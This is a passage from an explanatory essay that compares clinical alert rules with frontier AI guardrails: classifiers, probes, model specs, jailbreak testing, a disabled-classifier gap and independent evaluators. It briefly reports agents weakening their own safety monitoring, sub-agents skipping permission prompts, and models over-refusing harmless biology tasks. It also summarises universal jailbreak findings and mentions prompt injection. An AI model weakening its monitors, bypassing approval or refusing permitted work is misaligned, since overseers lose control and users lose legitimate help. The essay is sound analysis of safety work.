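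Human review, which seems a careful compromise, would send 86% of these conversations to a person. A service with 10,000 similar conversations a day would need about 8,600 reviews. At two minutes each, that is around 36 people working full eight-hour shifts. The burden varies a lot with the conversations. The same policy would have sent only 42 of the original 294 (14%) to a person.

Many of the unknowns came from a specification gap in the wording of the questions, not in the rules that the solver checked. The instructions didn't specify whether the model should answer "none" or "undetermined" when a message gave no sign of distress. For example, a user might ask how antidepressants work without mentioning their mood. If the model answers "none", the reply passes, but "undetermined" counts as high distress and adds a referral. Of the 364 added referrals, 359 came from undetermined grades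 of distress or impairment.

Whether blocking an unknown is worthwhile depends on how often it hides a real crisis. Let p be that chance, and suppose a missed crisis is C times as bad as a needless block. Blocking is then better if:

p × C > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + C)

If missing a crisis is 200 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt, blocking is justified when more than about 0.5% of unknowns are real crises. The 500 prompts can't provide that percentage because their selection favoured harmless ones. They show how often the policy blocks harmless prompts, but the researchers say they have no evidence either way on whether it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

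They showed the drawbacks to the two clinicians, who decided in August 2026 to keep the cautious policy. That choice is defensible if blocking does little harm, but a person in distress who gets a standard message instead of an answer may leave. Handschuh and colleagues advise against always taking the strictest verdict when it can itself do harm. Lyu and colleagues don't consider their system ready for users and haven't tested the wording of the replacement messages.

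The policy also does nothing about facts that the model reports confidently but wrongly. For example, a user might reveal a crisis over several messages, none of which is alarming alone. The system reads one message at a time, so it could record "no crisis signal" for each one and never record an unknown.

Software can also give a missing value a harmless-looking default by accident. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a wound-care assistant that surrounds a language model with keyword rules and a filter for banned phrases. To keep its dashboard running, the software replaces missing measurements, including wound area and pain level, with 0.0. An unmeasured wound could therefore look like a healed one. If two wounds measure 10 and 8 square centimetres and a third is unmeasured, the average comes out at 6 instead of 9. The software already uses a marker for missing text,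 so it could have used one for missing numbers too.

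## Written policies and classifiers around frontier models, 2022 to 2026

A mental-health chatbot can rely on four checks covering a few subjects, but a company that offers a general-purpose model has to decide what the model may say about chemistry, medicine, hacking and everything else people ask about. The company writes those decisions in a policy, which serves much the same purpose as a clinical guideline, and someone then has to turn the policy into software.

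### From a written policy to a working check

The simplest method is an exact-match filter, which searches the text for listed words or phrases. It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. But a filter on the word "kill" will block a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process, and it will miss a threat that is worded differently.

Programmable dialogue rules respond to what a user's message means. In 2023 the chip company Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers write rules for a conversation, such as "if the user asks for a diagnosis, recommend a doctor". A language model matches the user's message to one of the listed intentions, and the rule determines what happens next. Handschuh and colleagues call this arrangement "Rules Steer the Model". It can fail because the model picks the wrong intention, which is an input failure, or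 because the user's intention isn't on the list, which is a specification gap.

A guard classifier is a learned model that sorts text into the policy's categories. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier was trained on human-labelled examples to score text for hate, self-harm, violence and other categories. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a language model that reads the list of categories together with the conversation. Developers can therefore edit the list without retraining the classifier, though it may apply an unfamiliar category less reliably.

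Labelling examples by hand is slow, so Anthropic has a language model write them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, "purifying restricted chemicals" is on the restricted list and "explaining high-school chemistry" on the permitted one.
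2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each item.
3. Software multiplies the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and adding known attack styles.
4. The team trains one classifier on users' inputs and another on the model's outputs, adding a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

Each example gets its label from the constitution item used to generate it. If an item is in the wrong list, the classifier will learn the mistake from every example generated from that item. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model has the same weakness because it was trained on a hand-written definition of sepsis.

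Written rules can also shape the main model during training. With the rule-based rewards that OpenAI described in 2024, a second model checks whether short statements are true of each draft reply, such as that a refusal judges the user. Drafts that fit the desired statements earn a higher reward, so the main model becomes more likely to write similar replies. This method changes the model itself instead of adding a guardrail, so an auditor has no separate rule to inspect when a particular refusal looks wrong.

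### One question through the stack

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot why mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, and the chatbot's developer uses all of these methods. The scores in this example are invented, but the last three steps follow Anthropic's recent design.

1. The exact-match filter finds none of its listed phrases.
2. The dialogue rules cover medical and legal advice, so none applies.
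3. The main model, which its training has taught to answer safety questions, starts to write a reply.
4. A probe checks the reply as it appears. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The words "toxic gas" raise the probe's score to 1.0, above the threshold of 0 for a closer look.
5. A larger classifier reads the question and the partial reply together and gives a score of −3.0.
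6. The system combines the scores: 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = −0.8. This is below the blocking threshold of 0, so the teacher gets the rest of the answer.

The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their probe is a logistic regression, like version 1 of the Epic model, but its inputs are the main model's activations instead of pulse and lactate. It adds little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

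The probe scores every token in a reply, which may have several hundred, and one high score is enough to stop the reply. The Anthropic team therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word is less likely to block a harmless reply.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's 2025 results come from three versions of its classifiers, and it is easy to combine the best figure from each by mistake.

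| Version | Subject | Claude.ai traffic refused | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Over 3,000 hours of attempts by people |
| Improved | The same | About 1.74% | A sample of prompts from those attempts |
| Improved, narrower | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Automated attacks |

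In the first test, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part, and none obtained detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype they attacked refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The narrower version blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and used 23.7% more compute. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

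One report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the team found that the classifier had correctly flagged the reply and a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens through. Similarly, errors in building and handling rules were the largest group among the 68 hospital malfunctions.

The 2026 system combines the probe with a second-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three earlier designs, counting the attacks that got substantial answers to at least six of eight test questions.

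| Design | Relative computing cost | Successful attacks / attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and reply together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

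The last design ran in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Out of 10,000 requests, about 550 would get a closer look and five would be refused.

The saving in computation is large and convincing. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the last design had been as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 successful attacks in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models, questions and payments also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though with considerable effort.

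The refusal rates also depend on the thresholds, which the team set so that each of the first two designs would refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations. A stricter threshold would have stopped more attacks, but it would also have blocked more harmless questions from chemistry students.

### Google's probes and OpenAI's layers

Google's published tests cover a harder subject, cyberattacks, where requests from attackers and security professionals can look almost identical. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with such attacks. They compared probes with a language model instructed to classify each request.

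| | Language model as classifier | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

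The selected probe did about as well as the language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests that were hardest for the probe to classify to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. These findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. However, the figures come from test sets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer a current model.

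OpenAI also screens in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that are. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse dangerous requests.

These layers can hide each other's failures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model in several configurations. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one misuse test, although an earlier model had refused them. Variants with every safeguard on refused them all, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

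This was a silent failure in one layer, and outside testers found it only because OpenAI let them switch off another. OpenAI's layers were more independent than the robot and barcode scanner in San Francisco, because the classifiers still worked when the model failed to refuse.

### Refusing harmless requests

A system with a low average refusal rate can still frustrate a few users, such as working chemists, by often refusing their harmless requests. Anthropic's narrower 2025 classifiers added few refusals on ordinary traffic, but Sharma and colleagues report a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

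This is partly a specification gap, like the skin cream in the kidney rule, where the author described the danger but not similar harmless cases. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting false refusals, and they expanded that list after the prototype. But a longer list can't solve the whole problem, because graduate chemistry overlaps with weapons chemistry. A developer can also consider who is asking. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards.

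False refusals also vary widely between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen for danger and counted how often each refused the task.

| Model | Refused on toxins | Refused on harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |

Sonnet 5 refused toxins slightly more often than Opus 4.8 did, but it refused harmless sequences more than five times as often. The task was to identify dangerous sequences, so refusing a toxin wasn't a success either. As with the three definitions of sepsis, the scoring rule had a large effect on the result. Counting refusals as detections, instead of leaving them out, changed the measured detection rate about tenfold.

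Some benchmarks obscure the difference between false refusals and misses. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) gives the formula it uses for XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts:

Wrong rate = (250/450) × share of harmless prompts refused + (200/450) × share of harmful prompts answered

A model that refuses 18% of the harmless prompts and answers none of the harmful ones gets a combined score of 10%, the same as a model that refuses no harmless prompts and answers 22.5% of the harmful ones. The score doesn't distinguish irritating refusals from potentially dangerous answers, so, as with an override rate, a developer can't use it to tell which problem to fix.

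### Missing categories and disagreement between readers

In February 2025 OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI intended the new version's section on limits to cover every reason for a model to refuse a request. By March 2026 the company was describing additions for autonomous agents and for users under 18. The earlier text had gaps partly because some of these cases hardly existed when OpenAI wrote it.

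A policy can cover a case and still leave people unsure what to do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) proposes a good standard for a rule: one reader should be able to write a reply that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the limits. This resembles the early GLIF test, in which two people encoded each guideline and produced substantially different versions. OpenAI says its staff often agree once they write down the trade-offs precisely, and that passages with several reasonable readings are one reason it revises the policy. It gives no agreement rate, so outsiders can't compare its policy with, for example, the encoded NICE rules that three clinicians checked.

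The available numbers are only indirect evidence. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) tested software that sorts refusals by their reason, and the best versions matched the majority of human labellers about 52% of the time. That figure might reflect weak software, unclear categories or disagreement among the labellers. The mental-health study provides more direct evidence, because its two clinical raters sometimes disagreed on whether the crisis check applied.

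Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that few independent guidelines exist to help companies write model specs, and they list eight open problems.

### Long conversations, other languages and files

A sound policy also fails if the classifier mislabels the text. Google's researchers kept the definition of an attack the same and changed the length of the text around it. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long inputs, and another design trained only on short examples missed 88%.

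The selected probe scores short stretches of text separately and keeps the highest score, which reduced the misses to 3%. But a longer text is more likely to produce a high score by accident, just as a longer hospital stay is in a sepsis study. One of Google's other designs missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Training on long examples also worked, but it took about 22 times the resources.

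Attacks spread over several turns remain difficult to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate for short attacks. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 without giving it the earlier conversation. At a threshold that wrongly refused 5% of harmless cases, Llama Guard 3 missed about 80% of attacks in one data set, and at 15% false refusals it still missed 65%. *Conf-Guard*'s proposed method missed 63% at the 5% level when it also read the model's replies. The sample was small, and Llama Guard 3 is much weaker than the classifiers that large companies now use.

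Some failures come from giving the classifier only half of the exchange. A classifier that reads only the reply "about forty" can't tell whether it is someone's age or a drug dose, just as a laboratory value is ambiguous without its unit. Anthropic roughly halved the rate of successful attacks by replacing separate classifiers with one that reads both sides.

There is less evidence for other languages. Anthropic translates training examples and includes translated prompts in its tests, but the headline figure of 95% combines many kinds of attack, so the rate could be much lower in a language with little training data.

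Files and tool outputs raise a further problem because their text may come from a stranger instead of the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate tests for images, multi-turn attacks and prompt injection, in which text from an outside source contains instructions aimed at the model. Separate tests are sensible because a good score on typed questions is weak evidence of performance on web pages or photographs. Sharma and colleagues tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to other uses.

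### PPV when danger is rare

Sepsis affects a few patients in every hundred. Requests for serious help with a weapon are presumably far rarer, though nobody outside the companies can count them. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is truly dangerous and that a system detects 90% of those. For the share of traffic flagged, take Anthropic's 0.05%. In a million requests:

1. Ten are dangerous, and the system flags nine of them.
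2. The system flags 500 requests in total, so 491 of them are harmless.
3. The PPV is 9 / 500, or 1.8%.

| Assumed share of dangerous requests | Correct flags per million requests | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.18% |

In the middle row, the guardrail's specificity is about 99.95%. MetroHealth's sepsis model had a specificity of 96%, so its false-alarm rate was about 80 times higher, yet its PPV was 20%. The guardrail's PPV is lower only because dangerous requests are so much rarer than sepsis. If its specificity were 96%, the guardrail would wrongly block 40,000 requests in every million.

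A low PPV does less harm here than in a hospital. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a typical user who sends 20 requests a day would be blocked about once every 100 days, too rarely to cause alert fatigue. A chemist would probably be blocked more often. But anyone who reviews the flagged conversations would read about 55 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Each false block is also a hard stop, because the user can't click past it.

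Google builds the rarity of attacks into its choice of threshold. Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. They seem to be treating a false alarm as ten times worse, but these weights apply to rates, and there are far more ordinary requests than attacks. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, and let one missed attack be as bad as C false alarms. The average harm per request is:

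(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × C × miss rate

This matches Google's weights only if π × C / (1 − π) equals 5 / 50, or 0.1. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, C is about 10,000, so Google's threshold would weigh one missed attack the same as 10,000 false alarms.

The assumed detection rate of 90% is the weakest part of the PPV calculation, because rare misses are hard to count. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes an early classifier that filtered descriptions of injury out of a language model's writing. Its estimated failure rate was about 1 in 45,000 accepted texts, but the test data contained so few misses that a handful of unseen ones could have made the true rate much higher. Detecting attacks also differs from detecting sepsis because attackers change their methods when one fails.

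### Explicit rules or judgement

Developers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour they should write down. OpenAI argued for explicit rules in its March 2026 account of the Model Spec. Published rules let outsiders tell whether an odd reply is a fault or a deliberate choice, make replies to similar requests more alike, and give testers something to measure. OpenAI has released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Such scenarios would be much harder to write for an instruction such as "be wise".

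The opposing view is that a capable model should understand the purpose of its instructions and work out what they leave unstated. Authors can't anticipate every case, as the twelve decisions behind one sentence about a CT scan showed. A model that follows a rule literally will fail in the cases its author overlooked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is separate from the document behind its classifiers, leans towards this view by emphasising character over rules.

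OpenAI replied in March that intelligence doesn't settle questions of value. A clever model can solve an equation without detailed rules, but cleverness doesn't determine how to weigh a user's freedom against a risk to someone else. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make those choices itself, and the public would have no specific rules to dispute. OpenAI also argued that ambiguity does more harm as models do more on their own, but it conceded that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters.

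On 29 October 2026 OpenAI moved some way towards relying on models' judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The updated spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the spec drops most of the style rules, keeps firm limits where people need protection, and describes behaviour that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect".

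Dropping style rules is partly ordinary maintenance. OpenAI had explained in March that some rules, such as one advising models to show their work before answering a calculation, existed to make up for weaker models. Later models learned to do this without the rule, so it no longer helped, much like the alerts Vanderbilt's staff switched off.

The new headings make the change look larger than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute limits are the same, the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users is basically unchanged, and the document still consists of principles and rules for action. Mowshowitz also objects to the removal of "love humanity", arguing that the phrase was more than a point of style.

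Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. This would be a serious fault in a document that relies on judgement. A tester who tried the kidney rule only at eGFR values of 5 and 90 would get the same results whether the limit was 30 or 45. OpenAI's own advice in March was to choose examples near the boundary.

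The new Spec also limits the model's use of judgement. Mowshowitz quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. GPT should instead point out what the user may have overlooked and let them decide. Ordinary prescribing alerts work the same way, and the hospital evidence suggests that people will stop reading such warnings if most are useless.

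Hospitals have seen both fixed rules and human discretion fail. The Philadelphia hard stop had no exception for urgent warfarin treatment, which a pharmacist with some discretion could have allowed. In Alabama, prescribers had complete discretion and overrode alerts about life-threatening allergies almost as often as the other alerts. But those prescribers were at least separate from the software that warned them. When a model interprets its own instructions, the same system makes the judgement and acts on it, unless a separate classifier checks the result.

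That favours fixed rules and separate classifiers for the few subjects where one mistake could be catastrophic, and judgement for most other requests. Developers could test this division by training one copy of a model on a document of detailed rules and another on a document of values with hard examples, then giving both copies cases that neither document covers. Independent reviewers who didn't know which copy wrote each reply could then rate the replies and record how often they agreed with one another.

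## Upkeep, human approval and outside checks for frontier guardrails

A separate classifier can only block dangerous requests in the traffic it runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The company disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

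### Eleven months without a classifier

About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A software flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the flagged traffic never reached a reviewer.

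The classifier worked, and the medical reasoning behind Boston's lead-test reminder was sound. In both cases, an error in handling the safeguard silently kept it from running. Alert counts dropped visibly when the Boston reminder stopped, but Anthropic's classifiers had never run on these platforms, so there was no drop to see.

Checking that every platform produced some flags would still have revealed the problem. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, the classifiers would have stopped about 200 of them daily, so a count of zero should have stood out within a day. Anthropic could also have used the Leapfrog test's method, sending a known dangerous request through each route to see whether anything blocked it.

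After finding the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming (staged attacks) | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last row and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either good or bad purposes. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which these counts don't measure.

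Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed. It also raised its February assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low". The February assessment hadn't considered the feedback platforms, so the safety review also had a specification gap.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the company's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not found it on its own.

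The clinical lesson about silent failures applies to frontier guardrails. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, something a prescribing rule cannot do.

### Keeping up with models and threats

A guardrail can become outdated when the model behind it improves, even if the guardrail's text, classifier and users stay the same. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. If a filter misses 5% of hacking requests, the damage is limited when the model writes poor attacks but could be disastrous with this one, so OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards.

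Companies also update guardrails that block too much. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the block:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
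3. The team produced new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and advanced research that could be misused, while allowing more harmless questions.

The rewriting took several weeks, which is quick by the standards of clinical guidelines. The update reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5, the weaker model, by about 85%. But Anthropic didn't publish the miss rate before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more dangerous requests through, just as a drop in alerts alone doesn't show whether a clinical system is missing more problems.

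In May 2025, Anthropic described several measures for keeping up with new threats. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for attempts to get around the safeguards. The company also pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for new methods. These measures resemble the continuous search for evidence that keeps a living clinical guideline up to date.

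Anthropic also exempts some vetted users from the classifiers' restrictions. This reduces false refusals for legitimate researchers, but each exemption could apply to the wrong traffic, as the internal flag did. A list of every exemption, each with an owner and an expiry date, would help in the same way that a dependency list helps a hospital.

Developers also change the written policy, and it can be hard to tell whether a change is maintenance or loosening. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be easier to test, but a company that changes a limit as its models approach it should publish its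 reasons, as a hospital should if it raises the threshold on a sepsis alert.

Like clinical rules, AI safeguards go stale, partly because the system behind them gets more capable every few months, a problem hospitals rarely face.

### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that edits files or runs commands may ask a person for permission. The prompt looks like a prescribing alert, and a user can dismiss it just as quickly. But a prescribing alert appears because a rule has found a possible danger, whereas a permission prompt often appears because the action belongs to a broad type, such as running a command. Most actions of that type are safe, and approving a safe action is correct, so a high approval rate is even weaker evidence of carelessness than a high override rate for prescribing alerts.

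In a hypothetical example, an agent asks each of two users for permission 1,000 times, and ten of the actions are dangerous. One user reads every prompt, while the other refuses about one in twenty without reading them.

| | Reads every prompt | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 950 | 950 |
| Dangerous actions refused (of 10) | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Harmless actions refused (of 990) | 40 | 49 or 50 |

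Both users approve 95% of prompts, near the top of the 46% to 96% range for clinical override rates, but only one provides any protection. A third user who approved everything would be right 99% of the time but provide no protection.

A developer could tell these users apart by comparing approval rates for risky and routine actions, as the Alabama allergy data suggest. If people approve deleting a database as often as opening a text file, they probably aren't reading the requests. The developer could also plant dangerous requests in a test environment, where approving them does no harm, and count how many people refuse.

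There is reason to expect approvals to go worse than overrides. A doctor who overrides an alert is defending a prescription they chose, often with knowledge of the patient that the software lacks, while a person who approves an agent's command is accepting the agent's choice and may not understand the command. But a developer can remove many prompts without removing protection. If the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach anything important, it needs to ask only before acting outside it. Anthropic lists sandboxing and blocking classifiers among the controls on its internal use of models.

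Agents can also skip permission prompts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes a case in which outdated instructions led unmonitored sub-agents, which other agents start and direct, to do so. The approval rate would not show this, because it counts only the prompts that people see.

The clinical lesson only partly applies. Frequent, uninformative prompts probably teach people to stop reading them, but we can't estimate how many dangerous actions users let through from the override studies or from an approval rate alone.

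### Who may publish what

The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because it had the scores and its own patients' records. Several other hospitals repeated the test on their own patients. Outsiders can test a chatbot in a similar way by sending it dangerous questions. But they can't find out from the public product whether a classifier is missing on a contractor platform, or what happened during training. To learn those things, they need access on terms the company sets.

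Those terms have changed quickly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and their conclusions stayed the same. But readers can't learn much from the absence of bad reviews if the company can block them.

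In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive ones (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

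OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four participating organisations, each with its own task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, for example, will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, due to start in early December.

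| Evaluator and company | What it may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August report | Its review, if Anthropic agreed | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Results of its risk assessments | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
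| Transluce at OpenAI | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

The OpenAI terms include some useful protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, which isn't taking payment from OpenAI, will publish a record of its access requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

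The rule about employees' statements could keep a monitoring failure out of Apollo's published findings. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If the fault had also stopped the logging, as at Anthropic, there might be little other evidence. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report that it had declined, but not what the engineer had said.

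In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

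Some control over publication is reasonable. Publishing the poor AUROC of Epic's sepsis model doesn't help anyone harm patients, while a detailed account of a jailbreak could help an attacker. That risk justifies giving a company time to fix a fault before the evaluator describes it, which is among the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), but it doesn't justify hiding the fault's existence indefinitely. The companies also have commercial reasons. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

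An outside reader can add something even when much of the evidence stays private. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate, and Epic's AUROC for predicting billing codes may have been too, but in both cases an outsider was better placed to point out what was obscured.

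Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Another concern is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic does this even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

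Clinical research has conflicts of interest too. Vendors' employees took part in both the Colorado sepsis study and the test of Medi-Span. Their results were still useful, partly because other people could check them. The new arrangements are weaker because few others can check the results. OpenAI's four evaluators mostly have different questions, so the others may not correct one evaluator's mistake. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that publishes an unfavorable result could lose its access, whereas a hospital would keep its patient records.

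As with clinical decision support, outsiders find problems in frontier guardrails that developers overlook. The independence that made the sepsis studies persuasive only partly carries over. METR can now see far more of Anthropic's systems than Michigan could see of Epic's, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do so.

### Attackers adapt and patients do not

A patient with sepsis doesn't study the alert and change their symptoms to avoid it. Someone who wants help with a weapon can reword a blocked request and try again. Suppose a guardrail blocks 95% of attempts, and the attempts succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of 50 gets through is:

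1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

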